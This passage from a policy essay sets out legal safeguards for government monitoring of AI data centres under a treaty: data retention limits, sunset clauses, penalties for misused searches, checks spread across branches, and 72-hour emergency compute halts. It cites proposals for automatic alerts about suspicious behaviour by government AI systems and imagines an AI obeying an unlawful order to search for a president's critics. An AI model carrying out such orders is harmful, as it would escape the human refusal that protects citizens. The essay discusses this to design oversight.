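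- It should also name the databases that monitors may use. Freigang and colleagues found that the law in more than half of their 20 countries does not clearly do this for financial intelligence units. Other agencies should get answers to approved requests, never a copy of the whole registry.
- Monitors should delete information about a cleared site within 90 days and an unresolved suspicion after two years, unless a judge extends the time. Logs of searches should last ten years. If the owner wants lasting proof of innocence, the monitors can keep a one-line certificate.
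- The powers should end when the treaty does, or when the country leaves it. Court approvals should expire on the same day, which would prevent the kind of nine-month extension that followed the lapse of Section 702. A treaty could last for decades, so Congress should also have to renew the powers every three years.
- Government laboratories should face the same limits as companies, including the NSA's own.
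- Every quarter the regulator should publish the number of tips, flags, surveillance approvals, inspections and confirmed violations. Figures like 109 flags and 9 violations would show the public how often the screen was wrong without identifying a site.
- An official who knowingly makes an improper search should lose access at once and face prosecution, and the person searched should be able to claim damages. An agency that tolerates repeated misuse should lose access as well.

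The US Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is an example of why penalties for agencies that misuse data need to be specific. It keeps a separate database of company owners, and in early 2025 it wrote procedures for dealing with agencies that broke the rules on using it. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the procedures did not specify which breaches would end an agency's access. FinCEN told GAO in March that it was developing further procedures.

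The law should also specify whether prosecutors may use monitoring data in court. Brazil's financial intelligence unit helped start an investigation of Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of former president Jair Bolsonaro. During the legal battles over that investigation, which the authorities eventually closed, the Supreme Court temporarily suspended many others that relied on the unit's information. Later rulings upheld the unit's power to share it, but further disputes have left prosecutors unsure of what they can use.

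### Putting the checks in different branches

A civilian regulator and an intelligence service may both answer to the same president, so splitting the work between them is only a partial safeguard. After the dismissals of 2025, Congress and the courts need to provide some of the checks.

*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes several measures that would suit AI monitoring. The government would log its use of AI comprehensively and keep the logs as federal records. Software would automatically report suspicious behaviour by government AI systems to an outside body, ideally something like the FISA Court or a congressional committee. National-security whistleblowers would be allowed to speak to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office would have more capacity to audit AI in security agencies.

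Forethought worries that an AI system might carry out an unlawful order that officials and soldiers can refuse, as some South Korean commanders did in 2024. An AI system that screened data centres could also search for a president's critics if told to. An automatic alert to a court and a committee would be harder to suppress than a report to an inspector the president can dismiss.

Some of these alerts would be false alarms too. A committee with a small staff could soon start ignoring them, much as investigators ignore unrequested financial intelligence. The committee would need the authority to inspect the underlying records and engineers to sort the alerts.

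Forethought thinks Congress could attach such rules to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which it has to pass anyway. The same bills could include the terms of a monitoring law.

### When four weeks is too long

Dividing authority takes time, and there might not be any in an emergency. The 400 chips in Ohio would need 29 days to reach the ceiling, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need only 1.2 days. No regulator could collect records, get a warrant, inspect the site and hear an appeal in that time. Forethought accepts that some of its rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, and takes seriously the risk of falling behind foreign rivals.

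Financial intelligence units have the same problem, because stolen money can cross several borders in a day. France's unit suspends a transaction on its own authority and immediately brings in prosecutors, who can turn the suspension into a judicial order. Freigang and colleagues call this a "short-circuit" system. Seven of the 20 units in their study cannot suspend a transaction at all.

A regulator could have a similar power to halt a site's computing for 72 hours. The order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it within that time, and the owner would get compensation if the order was a mistake. The regulator would report every order to Congress and include it in the quarterly figures. It would have to ask the judge before ordering a second halt at the same site.

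Scher and colleagues give the treaty body's Director-General broader emergency powers. If delay would pose a security risk, he can immediately change the computing thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of forbidden research. The changes lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. Automatic expiry is a good safeguard, but thirty days is a long time for one unelected official to decide what research is illegal around the world. It would be safer to let him lower a numerical threshold on his own but leave changes to the research ban to the Council.

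Emergencies justify quick action to stop something much more often than they justify collecting more information. A company can restart its chips after a three-day halt, but once an agency has copied customer data, nobody can erase what its staff have learned, and a military strike cannot be undone. One institution could safely order a short halt if the others reviewed it quickly, while copying data or using force should require agreement from several. Some halts would also do permanent harm. If a building under suspicion turned out to hold a hospital's computers, patients could suffer within hours, so the regulator should have to phone the operator before switching anything off.
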